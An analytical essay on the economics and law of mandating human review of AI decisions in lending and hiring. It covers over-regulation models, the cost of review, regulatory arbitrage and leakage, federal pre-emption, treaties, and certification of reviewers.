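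National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that the law gives employees no standalone right to sue, though they may try to bring claims under the Private Attorneys General Act. It also notes that the law does not define "primarily relies." An employer could escape the duty to corroborate by arguing that the software was only one of several factors, and employers cannot be sure how many of their competitors will do the same.

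The law is narrower than an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in October 2025, calling it "overly broad", as Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. He objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the vetoed bill also covered decisions such as hiring and promotion, protected independent contractors and usually required notice before an employer used a system.

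### When rules over-regulate

Newsom's objection to the earlier bill applies to rules in general, since they can suppress automation that would benefit everyone. *To Regulate or Not*, a 2020 paper by The Anh Han and three colleagues, examines this problem in a model of two teams racing to develop AI. Han's later study of voluntary commitments used the same model. Unsafe work is *s* times as fast as safe work and has probability *p* of causing a disaster.

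If the prize is near, two unsafe teams reach it *s* times as fast as two safe teams and keep it with probability 1 − *p*. They do better than the safe teams if (1 − *p*)*s* > 1, or *p* < 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe team that competes with a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe work spreads even at higher risks, as long as *p* < 1 − 1/(3*s*).

A rule requiring safety would improve the result for the teams only between these two limits. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the limits are the 33% and 78% given earlier. If it is twice as fast, they are 50% and 83%. According to the paper, when the prize is far off, policy should instead encourage risk-taking under some conditions.

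*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) added sanctions and rewards to the race. Teams can slow an unsafe rival or help a safe one, but doing so slows them down too. Simply copying a rival's last move did not make the race safer. Between the two limits, sanctions reduced unsafe work even when they slowed the punisher as much as the target. Below the lower limit, sanctions that slowed the target a lot and the punisher only a little could over-regulate, as in the later study.

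Rewards did not have that drawback, but they were usually less effective in the middle range. Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, and a reward adds 3 to a safe team's speed while taking 1.5 from the giver's. Rewarding teams then have the advantage over unsafe teams when the risk is above 44%, compared with 78% for safe teams that give no rewards. But safe teams that accept rewards without giving any always do better than those that give them too, so rewarding teams remain rare. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the risk is unknown, and that sanctions may work better when regulators know early that it is high.

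That advice may not apply to a government. In the model, rewards do no harm at low risk because teams stop giving them and then return to unsafe work. A government could keep paying lenders 3 a year for review. The payment would give them the same incentive as an expected penalty of 3 and could over-regulate in the same way.

The lenders' game shows what over-regulation could look like. Suppose better software would let two lenders without reviewers earn 7 each, but L is 3. It is still an equilibrium for both to comply and earn 6 each, but it is also an equilibrium for both to drop review and keep 4 each after penalties. Either way, they earn less than they would without the mandate.

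### Minimum standards and waiting periods

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, compares a minimum standard with a compulsory delay. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, is labelled incomplete, and concerns the release of AI systems rather than delegation to them. In its model, two firms improve their systems over time, and the first to release takes a larger share of the market, so both release too early. A minimum quality standard set at the socially best level solves this problem because neither firm can get ahead by releasing a worse system. A standard set too high delays release for too long.

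Qi argues that a compulsory wait between announcing a system and releasing it makes matters worse, because firms cannot improve the system during the wait and so announce earlier and release systems of lower quality. Suppose the gap to perfect quality closes at a continuous rate of 50% a year, two firms discount at 10%, and the first to release gets 60% of the market. By the formulas in Qi's preprint, both firms would release after 1.14 years, at 44% of perfect quality. With a six-month wait, they would announce after 0.64 years, and quality would fall to 27%.

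This result does not seem to follow from the preprint's assumptions. If both firms must wait equally long and neither can improve its system during the wait, the value of every option falls by the same proportion. Neither firm has a new reason to announce early, so both should release the same 44% system six months later. They would announce earlier if they could keep improving their systems during the wait, but then quality at release would not fall. The delay therefore seems useless in this model rather than harmful to quality, and a well-chosen standard is still better.

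The same distinction applies to rules about delegation. Requiring lenders to wait three days before a refusal takes effect would delay the news for borrowers without preventing any mistakes. Requiring reviewers to catch 60% of planted errors would target the mistakes and let each lender decide how to find them. But regulators would have to choose the right figure and design realistic tests, and the EU's late standards suggest that this could take years.

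### Does mandated oversight legitimise bad systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 policies and argues that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argues that the policies make governments more willing to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because having a person involved makes them seem safe. The official who was supposed to catch a mistake can also be blamed for it, as Elish warned.

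Some people who work with these rules share his concern. A speaker quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

Whether a mandate helps or does harm depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose an AI wrongly refuses 5% of applicants, weak reviewers reduce this to 4.5%, and experienced credit officers without the AI would wrongly refuse 3%. If the lender would otherwise have used the AI alone, the mandate lowers the error rate from 5% to 4.5%. But if regulators would have banned the AI and now allow it because a person is involved, the mandate raises the error rate from 3% to 4.5%. Green's objection is strongest for public agencies, which often need political approval for a new system. Private lenders can usually adopt software without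 it, so their alternative to a mandate is more likely to be unreviewed AI.

Another reply is that, besides correcting errors, a reviewer can explain a decision, hear evidence that was not in the file and listen to the applicant's complaints. But a reviewer who has no time or authority to change the result can provide little of this benefit.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan before the agency adopted it. A comparable rule for lenders would allow an AI to refuse applicants only after tests showed that the lender's reviewers caught enough of its mistakes. The rule would also keep lenders from coordinating on reviewers who catch nothing.

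### What mandatory review costs

Even effective review can cost more than it saves. In the earlier example of a lender with 100,000 applications a year, reviewers who caught 60% of the AI's 5,000 wrongful refusals prevented $1.5 million of harm. Suppose the AI refuses 40,000 applicants in all.

At 15 minutes per refusal and $50 an hour, the reviewers cost $500,000. If review delays each refusal by two days and each day of waiting costs an applicant $5, the delay costs another $400,000. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they approve 1% of the 35,000 applicants whom the AI correctly refused, and each of these loans loses $2,000, the lender loses $700,000. The total cost is $1.6 million, slightly more than the harm prevented.

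Requiring human review gives up the most benefit where the AI decides better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. For decisions that must be made within seconds, such as whether to block a fraudulent payment, waiting for a person could remove most of the benefit of using AI.

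A narrower mandate could avoid much of this cost. Suppose the lender reviews only the 10,000 refusals the AI is least confident about, which contain 4,000 of the 5,000 errors. Reviewers who catch 60% of those errors prevent $1.2 million of harm, while staff and delay cost $225,000. Even if reviewers wrongly approve 5% of the other 6,000 applicants, the bad loans add only $600,000 to the cost. A law that required review of every refusal would rule out this cheaper arrangement.

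## Moving decisions out of reach of the rule

An authority can impose fines, taxes and mandates only within its legal powers, and a lender may find it cheaper to move its decisions outside those powers than to keep its reviewers. Economists and lawyers use the term regulatory arbitrage for arranging a business so that a rule no longer applies to it, while the activity lawmakers wanted to change continues.

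Leakage is the number of unreviewed decisions a rule causes where it does not apply, as a share of the number it ends where it does. If a review mandate ends 100,000 unreviewed refusals a year at home but causes 30,000 more abroad, leakage is 30% and the mandate prevents a net 70,000 a year.

Leakage includes only refusals that the mandate pushed abroad. If foreign lenders would have automated those 30,000 refusals without the mandate, leakage is zero. It is negative if a lender that hired reviewers for its home market starts using them in other countries too.

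### Three ways out

A lender can avoid the mandate by moving the whole firm, including its headquarters, licence and staff, to a country without one. It can also keep its customers and serve them from abroad, with a foreign subsidiary making the decisions. Or it can move nothing and relabel the AI's decision as "decision support", advice that an employee formally accepts.

A company may need only paperwork to serve people from outside a rule's jurisdiction. In 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America had a contract with its American company instead of its Irish one, which put them beyond the law's reach.

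Relabelling can be even easier when a rule covers only decisions that rest "solely" or "primarily" on software, as the GDPR and California's law on dismissals do. Lawmakers can narrow this gap by basing rules on what the software does. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts some systems that merely prepare a human assessment, but not if they profile people, as credit scoring does.

### The cost of escape caps the penalty

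Let E be the yearly cost of the cheapest way for a lender to escape the rule. A lender that drops review pays the expected penalty L if it stays under the rule and E if it escapes, so it never has to pay more than the smaller of the two.

If E is 1.5, a lender that drops review alone earns at least 8 − 1.5 = 6.5, which is more than the 6 it earns if both keep review. No fine can make mutual restraint an equilibrium in the one-year game, because a lender facing a fine of 10 or 100 leaves instead of paying. If both leave, each earns 2.5. Without the rule each would have earned 4, so the rule costs each lender 1.5 and applicants gain nothing.

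A regulator in this position has to make escape harder. Once E is above 2, a large enough fine makes mutual restraint an equilibrium. But until E passes 3, the lenders remain in a stag hunt no matter how large the fine is.

Moving decisions out of the rule's reach may also be a one-time expense. At a discount factor of 0.9, a one-time cost of 15, or two and a half years of earnings under mutual restraint, is equivalent to 1.5 a year. At a discount factor of 0.5, it is equivalent to 7.5 a year. So patience makes a permanent escape more attractive, even though it also helps rivals cooperate through the threat of retaliation.

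A capped penalty can still support a grim trigger, the threat to end cooperation permanently after a violation, just as audits too rare to deter cheating alone can. If escaping the rule reduces a player's payoff by 1.5 every year, a grim trigger sustains review at any discount factor of at least 0.125.

Lenders will rarely have the same escape cost. Suppose A operates online and can leave for 0.5 a year, while B has branches and cannot leave, and L is 3.5. A drops review whatever B does. B then keeps review, because it earns 1 by keeping it and would earn 0.5 by dropping it, while A earns 7.5. The stricter the rule is for lenders that cannot leave, the more business moves to those that can.

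### When regulators compete

Governments may welcome lenders that leave other countries. Suppose two countries each have a lending industry worth 10 a year in jobs and taxes. If only one country drops its review mandate, it attracts business worth 3 from the other. Its unreviewed lenders also do harm worth 2 to its own residents and 2 to the other country's.

| | Country 2 keeps its mandate | Country 2 drops it |
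|---|---|---|
| Country 1 keeps its mandate | 10, 10 | 5, 11 |
| Country 1 drops it | 11, 5 | 6, 6 |

Each country does better by dropping its mandate whatever the other does, so the regulators face a prisoner's dilemma of their own. This is because half of the harm a country causes by dropping its mandate falls on the other country's residents. If all 4 units of harm fell on its own residents, a country would get only 9 by dropping its mandate alone, and both countries would keep theirs. Competition between regulators is therefore most dangerous where lenders serve many foreign borrowers.

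The evidence that regulators behave this way over AI is mostly predictions. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) expects companies to shop around among the EU's national "sandboxes", schemes for testing AI under a regulator's supervision, because authorities may interpret the same law differently. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts OpenAI's warning that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. A company that would benefit from lighter rules has a reason to give such a warning whether or not it would move. The paper disputes that countries must sacrifice oversight to keep pace, and says the "wild west" of Chinese AI development is largely a myth.

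### Federal pre-emption in the United States

A higher authority can end this competition. If a federal law set a floor by forbidding jurisdictions to drop the mandate, each jurisdiction in the table would get 10. If it set a ceiling by forbidding them to keep the mandate, each would get 6. Pre-emption, in which national law replaces state law, can do either, and American politicians have been arguing since 2025 about which it should do.

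State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills that year and enacted 131, according to a trade group's count reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds.

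In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a narrower one based on notices. Lawsuits from the AI company xAI and the Justice Department were still pending at the time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado loosened its rules after legal pressure, so the episode does not show that companies were leaving for other states.

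GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft House bill that covered state laws on AI development. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would bar states from placing new duties on developers of the largest models for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect rules for companies that use AI, so a state could still require lenders to keep reviewers.

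After Democrats won both houses in November, the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, set out to replace that ban with a federal minimum that states could exceed. She may go ahead without her Republican co-author (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The state governors' association also wants to divide authority, with Washington handling national and international risks and states governing how people use AI in areas the states already oversee (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

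The argument for a ceiling is that differing rules are expensive, especially for small firms. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group that counted the bills, warned that some services might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A floor would still let state rules differ, and someone would have to decide which state laws are stricter than the floor. For example, one state might require a person to look at every refusal while another might require reviewers to catch 60% of planted errors, and it is not obvious which protects borrowers more.

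### How much leakage researchers have found

British banking provides the closest measured parallel to the lenders. Between 1998 and 2007, the Financial Services Authority set a separate minimum capital requirement for each bank it supervised, ranging from 8% to 23% of risk-weighted assets. Higher requirements make lending more expensive, so banks lend less. The requirements applied to 104 British banks and subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not to the 173 branches that foreign banks ran in Britain under their home regulators.

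*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) examined how the branches responded when requirements changed for banks lending to the same industries. The regulator had based its decisions mainly on how banks were organised, not on the quality of their loans, which made the effect of the rule easier to isolate. For each percentage point that regulated banks cut their lending growth, branches raised theirs by about three. The average branch lent only a fifteenth as much as the average regulated bank, so together the branches replaced about a third of the lost lending. Total leakage was probably higher, since borrowers could also turn to banks abroad or to the bond market.

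More studies cover climate policy, but their findings are less consistent. An emissions trading system makes companies hold permits for the carbon they emit, and carbon leakage is the resulting rise in emissions elsewhere. The table draws on the review *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026).

| What the studies examined | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
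| Leakage overall | 25 modelling studies | Average 27%, ranging from −8% to 90% |
| International trade in goods | 3 studies of past data | No significant effect |
| Transfers between a company's own sites | 4 studies of past data | No significant effect on average |
| Investment | 4 studies of past data | Significant shift away from regulated areas |
| Electricity trade under California's system | 1 modelling study | 45% |

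The gap between models and observed trade has several possible explanations. The EU gave vulnerable industries many free permits, and carbon prices were low for years. Companies also cannot easily relocate physical plants, according to Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt, 2026). *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies*, by Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, covers 1,122 companies that reported emissions by region from 2007 to 2014. Leakage should be easiest within such companies, but the study found no significant shift out of the EU. In China's pilot systems, researchers did find companies moving emissions to unregulated sister firms, but in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, companies also cut emissions at their unregulated sites.

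Investment moved most in industries that are less tied to a place, and leakage occurs in electricity because a utility can import power from the next state without moving anything. Lending decisions are even easier to move, because a lender can send an application to software on another continent in under a second. The reassuring results for steel and cement are therefore a poor guide to lending. If a rule applied only where the software runs, leakage could easily exceed the one-third found in Britain.

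A loan is much harder to move than the decision about it. To lend in a country, a firm usually needs a licence, a way to collect payments and courts that will enforce the debt. Borrowers seldom move. Leakage from a rule tied to the borrower could therefore be small, although none of these studies tested such a rule.

### Rules that follow the borrower

Article 2 of the AI Act takes roughly this approach. The Act covers suppliers, wherever they are based, that put AI systems on the EU market, and firms in the EU that use those systems. It also covers suppliers and users elsewhere if the system's output is used in the EU. A lender in Singapore whose AI refused an applicant in Milan would probably be covered.

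Such a rule makes escape more expensive, because a lender can avoid it only by giving up those borrowers. In the lenders' game, a lender that left would lose a payoff of 6, which already accounts for the cost of reviewers. A lender would leave only if complying made the whole business unprofitable, which is more likely in a small market.

The legal claim is of little use if the regulator cannot collect. If a lender has no local assets, the regulator could instead withhold market access by refusing a licence, forbidding domestic banks to buy the lender's loans, or having courts decline to enforce those loans. This works on firms that have relocated and on those that never had an office in the country.

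Companies do sometimes give up part of a market. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* announced in June 2026 that the company would not offer Siri AI, its new assistant, on iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires it to open its devices to rival assistants. PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault* reports the European Commission's reply that the decision was Apple's alone and that the company had only asked for an exemption of at least 18 months. By October the two sides had not agreed, and Heute's *Apple-KI* gives the end of March 2027 as the best case for a launch.

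That dispute concerns competition and privacy, not human review. Withholding a product is also not leakage, because the same customers are not then served from elsewhere. But it affects the estimate of escape costs. Europe provides nearly 27% of Apple's sales, and Apple keeps most of that revenue because it still sells the phones there. A lender could likewise drop only the loans that are expensive to review, and the rule would then leave some borrowers with fewer lenders.

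### Border charges, reciprocity and recognition

A border adjustment charges imports for harm that domestic producers already pay for. *The EU must stop carbon leakage at the border*, in World Commerce Review, describes the EU's version for carbon, which sets the same price wherever the producer is located. The equivalent for lending would charge lenders for every wrongful refusal of a resident, whether they decided at home or abroad, so they would save nothing by moving the decision.

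This charge would be harder to collect than a carbon charge, because decisions do not pass through customs and a regulator cannot easily observe a foreign review team. The regulator could assume that refusals from abroad are unreviewed unless the lender, which has the evidence, proves otherwise. Domestic lenders would still be at a disadvantage in foreign markets, where their rivals would pay no charge.

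In the modelling studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, border adjustments lowered the carbon leakage rate by about 8 percentage points, well short of eliminating it. Some leakage happens because regulated countries burn less fuel, which makes fuel cheaper for everyone else, and a border charge cannot prevent that. Lending has no obvious counterpart to this effect, so a border charge might work better in lending if regulators could measure the errors.

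Regulators can also enforce each other's rules. Under Basel III, the international accord on bank capital, they agreed on reciprocity for one type of requirement. When Britain raises it for loans made in Britain, a foreign bank's home regulator applies the increase to that bank's British loans too. Aiyar and colleagues see their findings as support for this approach, which closes the gap that foreign banks' branches used. Two countries could similarly agree that each will inspect the review teams of its own lenders that serve the other's residents.

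Mutual recognition, by contrast, lets a lender operate in every member country under its home country's rules, which spares it from maintaining two kinds of review. But the lender can then choose the laxest member as its home and serve the others from there, so E falls to the price of a new licence. Recognition is safe only if the members first agree on a minimum standard, such as a share of planted errors that reviewers must catch, and test for it in the same way.

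### Treaties that grow

When more participants join a scheme, emissions have fewer places outside it to move to. In the models, leakage is about 4.7 percentage points lower for every additional 10% of world emissions that a scheme covers. Who joins also matters. One study in Chen and colleagues' review found that leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts.

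Countries still have a reason to leave the burden to others. The economist Scott Barrett showed in the 1990s that treaties that no outside authority enforces often attract few members when cooperation would be most valuable. A clause delaying the start until enough countries have joined helps, but in the earlier example of ten lenders, a pact that needed six members to take effect attracted only six.

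The Montreal Protocol also encouraged countries to join by restricting members' trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with non-members. Barrett gives these restrictions much of the credit for its success, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Suppose ten countries face the same payoffs as the ten lenders, so that requiring review costs a country 2 a year. Members now close their markets to lenders from non-members, and each closed market costs an outsider 0.5. An outsider loses 1.5 and stays out when there are three members, but it loses 3 and joins when there are six. Each new member makes staying out more expensive for the rest, so a treaty with a threshold of six now ends up with all ten countries as members.

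The threat to close a market has to be credible, because closing it also hurts the members' own borrowers. Leakage can make the threat more credible, because members have their own reason to shut out foreign lenders who would otherwise take over the unreviewed business.

This incentive does not apply to military delegation. A state does not need access to its rivals' markets to automate its own command system, though it may need their chips. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

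### When large markets export their rules

The legal scholar Anu Bradford has argued that strict rules in a large market often spread instead of driving business away. She calls this the Brussels effect. A company that cannot afford to leave the EU must meet EU standards there, and may then apply them everywhere because running two versions costs more. Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to its consumers worldwide in 2018. Bradford's argument applies best to rules that protect consumers, who cannot easily move, and to products that are hard to vary between markets.

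Facebook's change of terms in the same year shows what happens when splitting is easy. A lender's decision depends on whether reviewing refusals outside the EU costs more than running a separate process without review. If the reviews cost 2 a year and the separate process costs 0.3, it will review only EU refusals. If its business outside the EU is so small that the reviews cost 0.2, it will review all refusals.

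Software features designed for Europe are likely to spread further than human reviewers. A supplier that builds a credit-scoring system for Europe, with detailed logs and a way to reverse each decision, has little reason to remove those features for customers elsewhere. But each customer hires its own reviewers in each country and can leave the features unused. Other countries also have little European practice to copy so far, because Europe has postponed its oversight duties for credit scoring.

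## Customer demand, reputation and certification of human review

Lenders would keep their reviewers without any law or agreement if customers paid enough extra for reviewed decisions. Let v be that premium, the extra income a lender earns in a year from customers who believe a person reviews its decisions. A lender could dismiss its reviewers and still claim to have them. Let d be the chance that someone exposes the false claim, in which case the lender loses that year's premium.

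If B keeps review, A earns 6 + v by keeping it too. If A drops review and lies about it, it earns 8 + (1 − d)v on average. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium if

dv ≥ 2.

A premium of 4 is enough when d is 0.6, because an honest lender earns 10 and a lying one earns 9.6. When d is 0.4, the lying lender earns 10.4, so the same premium is too small. If nobody could expose a lie, no premium would be large enough, because a lender would collect it with or without reviewers.

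The product dv has the same effect as the expected penalty L. When it is between 2 and 3, the lenders face a stag hunt. For example, a premium of 4 and a d of 0.6 give a dv of 2.4, and each lender then has to be at least 60% sure that its rival will keep review for keeping it to make sense. At the same premium, keeping review becomes the dominant strategy only when d exceeds 0.75.

Fines for false advertising can make up for poor detection. With a premium of 4 and a d of 0.4, a fine of 1 for each exposed lie is just enough to make honesty worthwhile. When demand is weak, however, fines cannot keep review in place, because a lender can avoid them by dropping review openly. If the premium is 1.5, a lender earns 8 by doing this, compared with 7.5 for honestly providing review.

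If customers remember a lie for longer, a much smaller chance of exposure can keep a lender honest. Suppose a lender caught lying loses the premium permanently, while its rival keeps human review throughout. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a premium of 4, a 9% chance of exposure each year is enough to keep the lender honest, compared with 50% if customers forget after a year. Reputation did much less than contracts to increase cooperation among the language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested, but those models were partners in a game, not paying customers.

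### When the customer is someone else

The premium for human review has to come from people who pay the lender. Refused applicants never pay the lender, and borrowers whose loans the AI approved gain nothing from a review of refusals.

Applicants might still choose a careful lender before they know the outcome. In the earlier example, where the AI wrongly refuses 5% of applicants, review is worth $15 to the average applicant. It is worth much less to the applicants lenders most want. Someone with an excellent credit record and a 0.5% chance of wrongful refusal gains $1.50, while someone near the cut-off with a 20% chance gains $60. A lender that raised its rates to pay for reviewers would tend to lose its safest borrowers and attract riskier ones.

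In hiring, the employer buys the screening software, but a mistake mostly harms the applicant. Employers seem to tolerate those mistakes. In a 2021 survey of executives in the United States, Britain and Germany, 88% agreed that their systems screened out qualified candidates whose résumés did not match the job description exactly. Applicants can at least apply elsewhere. A defendant can't choose a court that makes less use of risk-scoring software, so courts earn no premium for using human judges, however strongly defendants prefer them.

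Customer demand is more likely to keep human review in place where the person who pays is also the person the decision affects, as when a patient chooses a clinic or a saver hires a financial adviser.

### What people say and what they pay

People say they strongly prefer human involvement in AI decisions. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers pairs of hiring systems and asked which one they would rather have evaluate them. The systems varied randomly in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected and which safeguards they offered. The table shows how much each change raised the chance that a job seeker chose a system.

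| Change in the hiring system | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a person decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a person decides among the rest, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| A person reviews rejections on appeal | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
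| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

Putting a person in charge mattered about as much as eliminating two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. An arrangement in which the AI screens applications first and a person reviews the rest still had about nine-tenths of the appeal of one in which a person decides every case. But that person never sees the applications the AI rejects, so an employer could win most of the goodwill with a reviewer who corrects none of the AI's wrongful rejections.

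Job seekers also valued the right to appeal about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If they had wanted appeals only to correct errors, they should have valued them more when errors were common. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may value such procedures partly as a sign of respect. Applicants may also doubt that appeals work in a system that makes many mistakes. Either way, such demand gives an employer little reason to make its reviewers effective.

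The job seekers made hypothetical choices, could not reject both systems, and gave up nothing to get the safeguards. Some people who dislike AI hiring apply anyway. On a five-point scale, participants rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 on average but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. An employer that tracks only the number of applications could therefore miss much of the dissatisfaction.

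When buyers spend real money, the preference for people can disappear. In *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), participants designed simple computer games with an AI coding agent, and an AI designed others without human help. Other participants tried the games and stated how much they would pay to play them, under a payment rule that rewarded honest answers. The paper's three studies involved 1,025 people in total. In the first, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those designed by people.

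Telling buyers whether a human or an AI had designed a game made no significant difference. Across the studies, the AI's games earned 6.8 cents more than the human games when buyers did not know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did. Buyers who were told correctly remembered the designer for 93% of games. Those who were not told could not distinguish the two, and gave the AI's games a 59% chance of being human work and the human games 58%.

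Conlon and Schwardmann's result suggests that a "made by humans" label has little value when the AI's product is visibly better. It does not show that borrowers would pay nothing for human review. A dull game wastes about a minute of a player's time, but a borrower who is wrongly refused can lose a home. The players could also judge the product for themselves.

Two other recent studies suggest that people want AI in some roles. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), an experiment with 572 participants, some decision-makers talked to a chatbot or another person before choosing how to split a possible lottery prize. They preferred the chatbot's advice, though neither kind changed how they split the money. The survey *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that people would pay a median of $5 a month for an AI agent that helps with personal finance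 and $2 for one that helps with mental health and emotional support. Where customers will pay extra for automation, they might pay less for a service that includes human review.

None of these studies measures what a borrower would pay for a reviewed credit decision, so the size of v in lending is unknown.

### Claims that nobody can check

A borrower may never learn whether a person really examined their application. In 1973, the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni used the term "credence qualities" for features that buyers cannot judge even after the purchase. Effective human review is one of these, so a company that doesn't provide it is unlikely to be exposed.

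George Akerlof showed in 1970 what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His example was used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one, a "lemon", offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw, which lowers the average quality and pushes the price down further.

Human review could disappear in the same way. Suppose ten lenders claim to review their decisions, but only five do. Customers would pay a premium of 4 if they were sure of getting review, but they know half the claims are false, so they pay 2. Review costs the five honest lenders 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5. The three with the highest costs stop reviewing decisions and stop claiming to. Only two of the remaining seven claims are now true, so the premium falls to about 1.1, and the last two honest lenders stop as well. All five could have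 provided review for less than the 4 that customers would have paid if they were sure of getting it.

A trustworthy label solves the problem by letting customers pay for review only where it exists. Most signs of oversight are easy to fake, so a certifier would have to test reviewers with planted errors. If it detected 90% of lapses and customers still paid a premium of 4, dv would be 3.6. Each lender would then do best by keeping review, whatever its rival did, provided the label cost less than 1 a year.

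Restaurant hygiene grades are the standard example of a successful label, though the evidence that they work has weakened. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post letter grades in 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%. In 2019, Daniel Ho and two colleagues found that better data did not support the fall in admissions, which had appeared because a large salmonella outbreak hit Southern California just before grading began. Ho had earlier found that nearly all restaurants in San Diego received an A, so diners could learn very little from the grade.

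Diners also have a personal reason to read a hygiene grade, since they could fall ill. Fairtrade coffee is a closer parallel to lending, because its buyers pay for other people to be treated fairly. In an experiment in 26 American grocery stores, published in 2015, Jens Hainmueller and colleagues found that a Fair Trade label raised sales of two coffees by almost 10%. When the stores also raised prices by 8% or 9%, sales of the more expensive coffee held steady, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30%. Some approved borrowers might likewise pay for refused applicants to be treated fairly, but those who choose a lender mainly for its low rates probably would not.

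### Who pays the certifier

A label loses its value if the certifier has a reason to pass everyone. Firms usually pay the certifiers that inspect them, and they prefer lenient ones. Benjamin Edelman found in a 2011 study that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without one. Dishonest sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's checks did not keep them out.

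Forbidding payments that depend on the result removes only part of an auditor's conflict of interest. Suppose an auditor earns $100,000 a year from a lender and expects to lose the contract if it reports a failure. This year's fee is the same whatever it reports, but at an annual discount factor of 0.9, the later fees it would lose are worth $900,000 today.

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, shows that different arrangements can work. Industrial plants there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and remeasured some of the emissions. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their plants cut pollution. Lenders could pay into a similar fund, which would choose an inspector for each lender.

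### Paying private regulators for what they catch

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how paying inspectors for each violation they find can fail in a regulatory market, which Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019. In such a market, the government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and every AI company has to hire one. Competition among the regulators is supposed to produce better ways of testing AI.

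In the model, companies race to develop AI and can see whether their regulator is good or poor. A good regulator detects 60% of unsafe companies, while a poor one detects none but saves 1 for each company it oversees. At intermediate levels of risk, companies would collectively do best by working safely, but they do not do so on their own and need a good regulator.

The table applies the model's formulas to a government payment of 1.2 per company. Earnings are relative to those of a poor regulator that receives no payment.

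| Payment rule | A good regulator earns | A poor regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for catching unsafe companies | −1 | 0 |
| Fee that the regulator loses if it misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

A good regulator makes companies behave safely, so it would not earn a bonus for catching unsafe ones, even if the bonus rose from 1.2 to 10. In the simulations, companies behaved as if there were no regulators when regulators were offered bonuses. The fee, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, led many regulators to invest in good tests, though some occasionally became complacent and unsafe work returned.

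A public regulator with the same detection rate did better in the intermediate range, where it deterred all unsafe work. But it also kept punishing companies when risk was low, even though taking chances then benefited the companies as a group. Private regulators mostly stopped investing when risk was low because they could not deter unsafe work and would lose their fees. This advantage of private regulators shrinks when AI harms outsiders, as it does in lending, because over-regulation then matters less than the harm.

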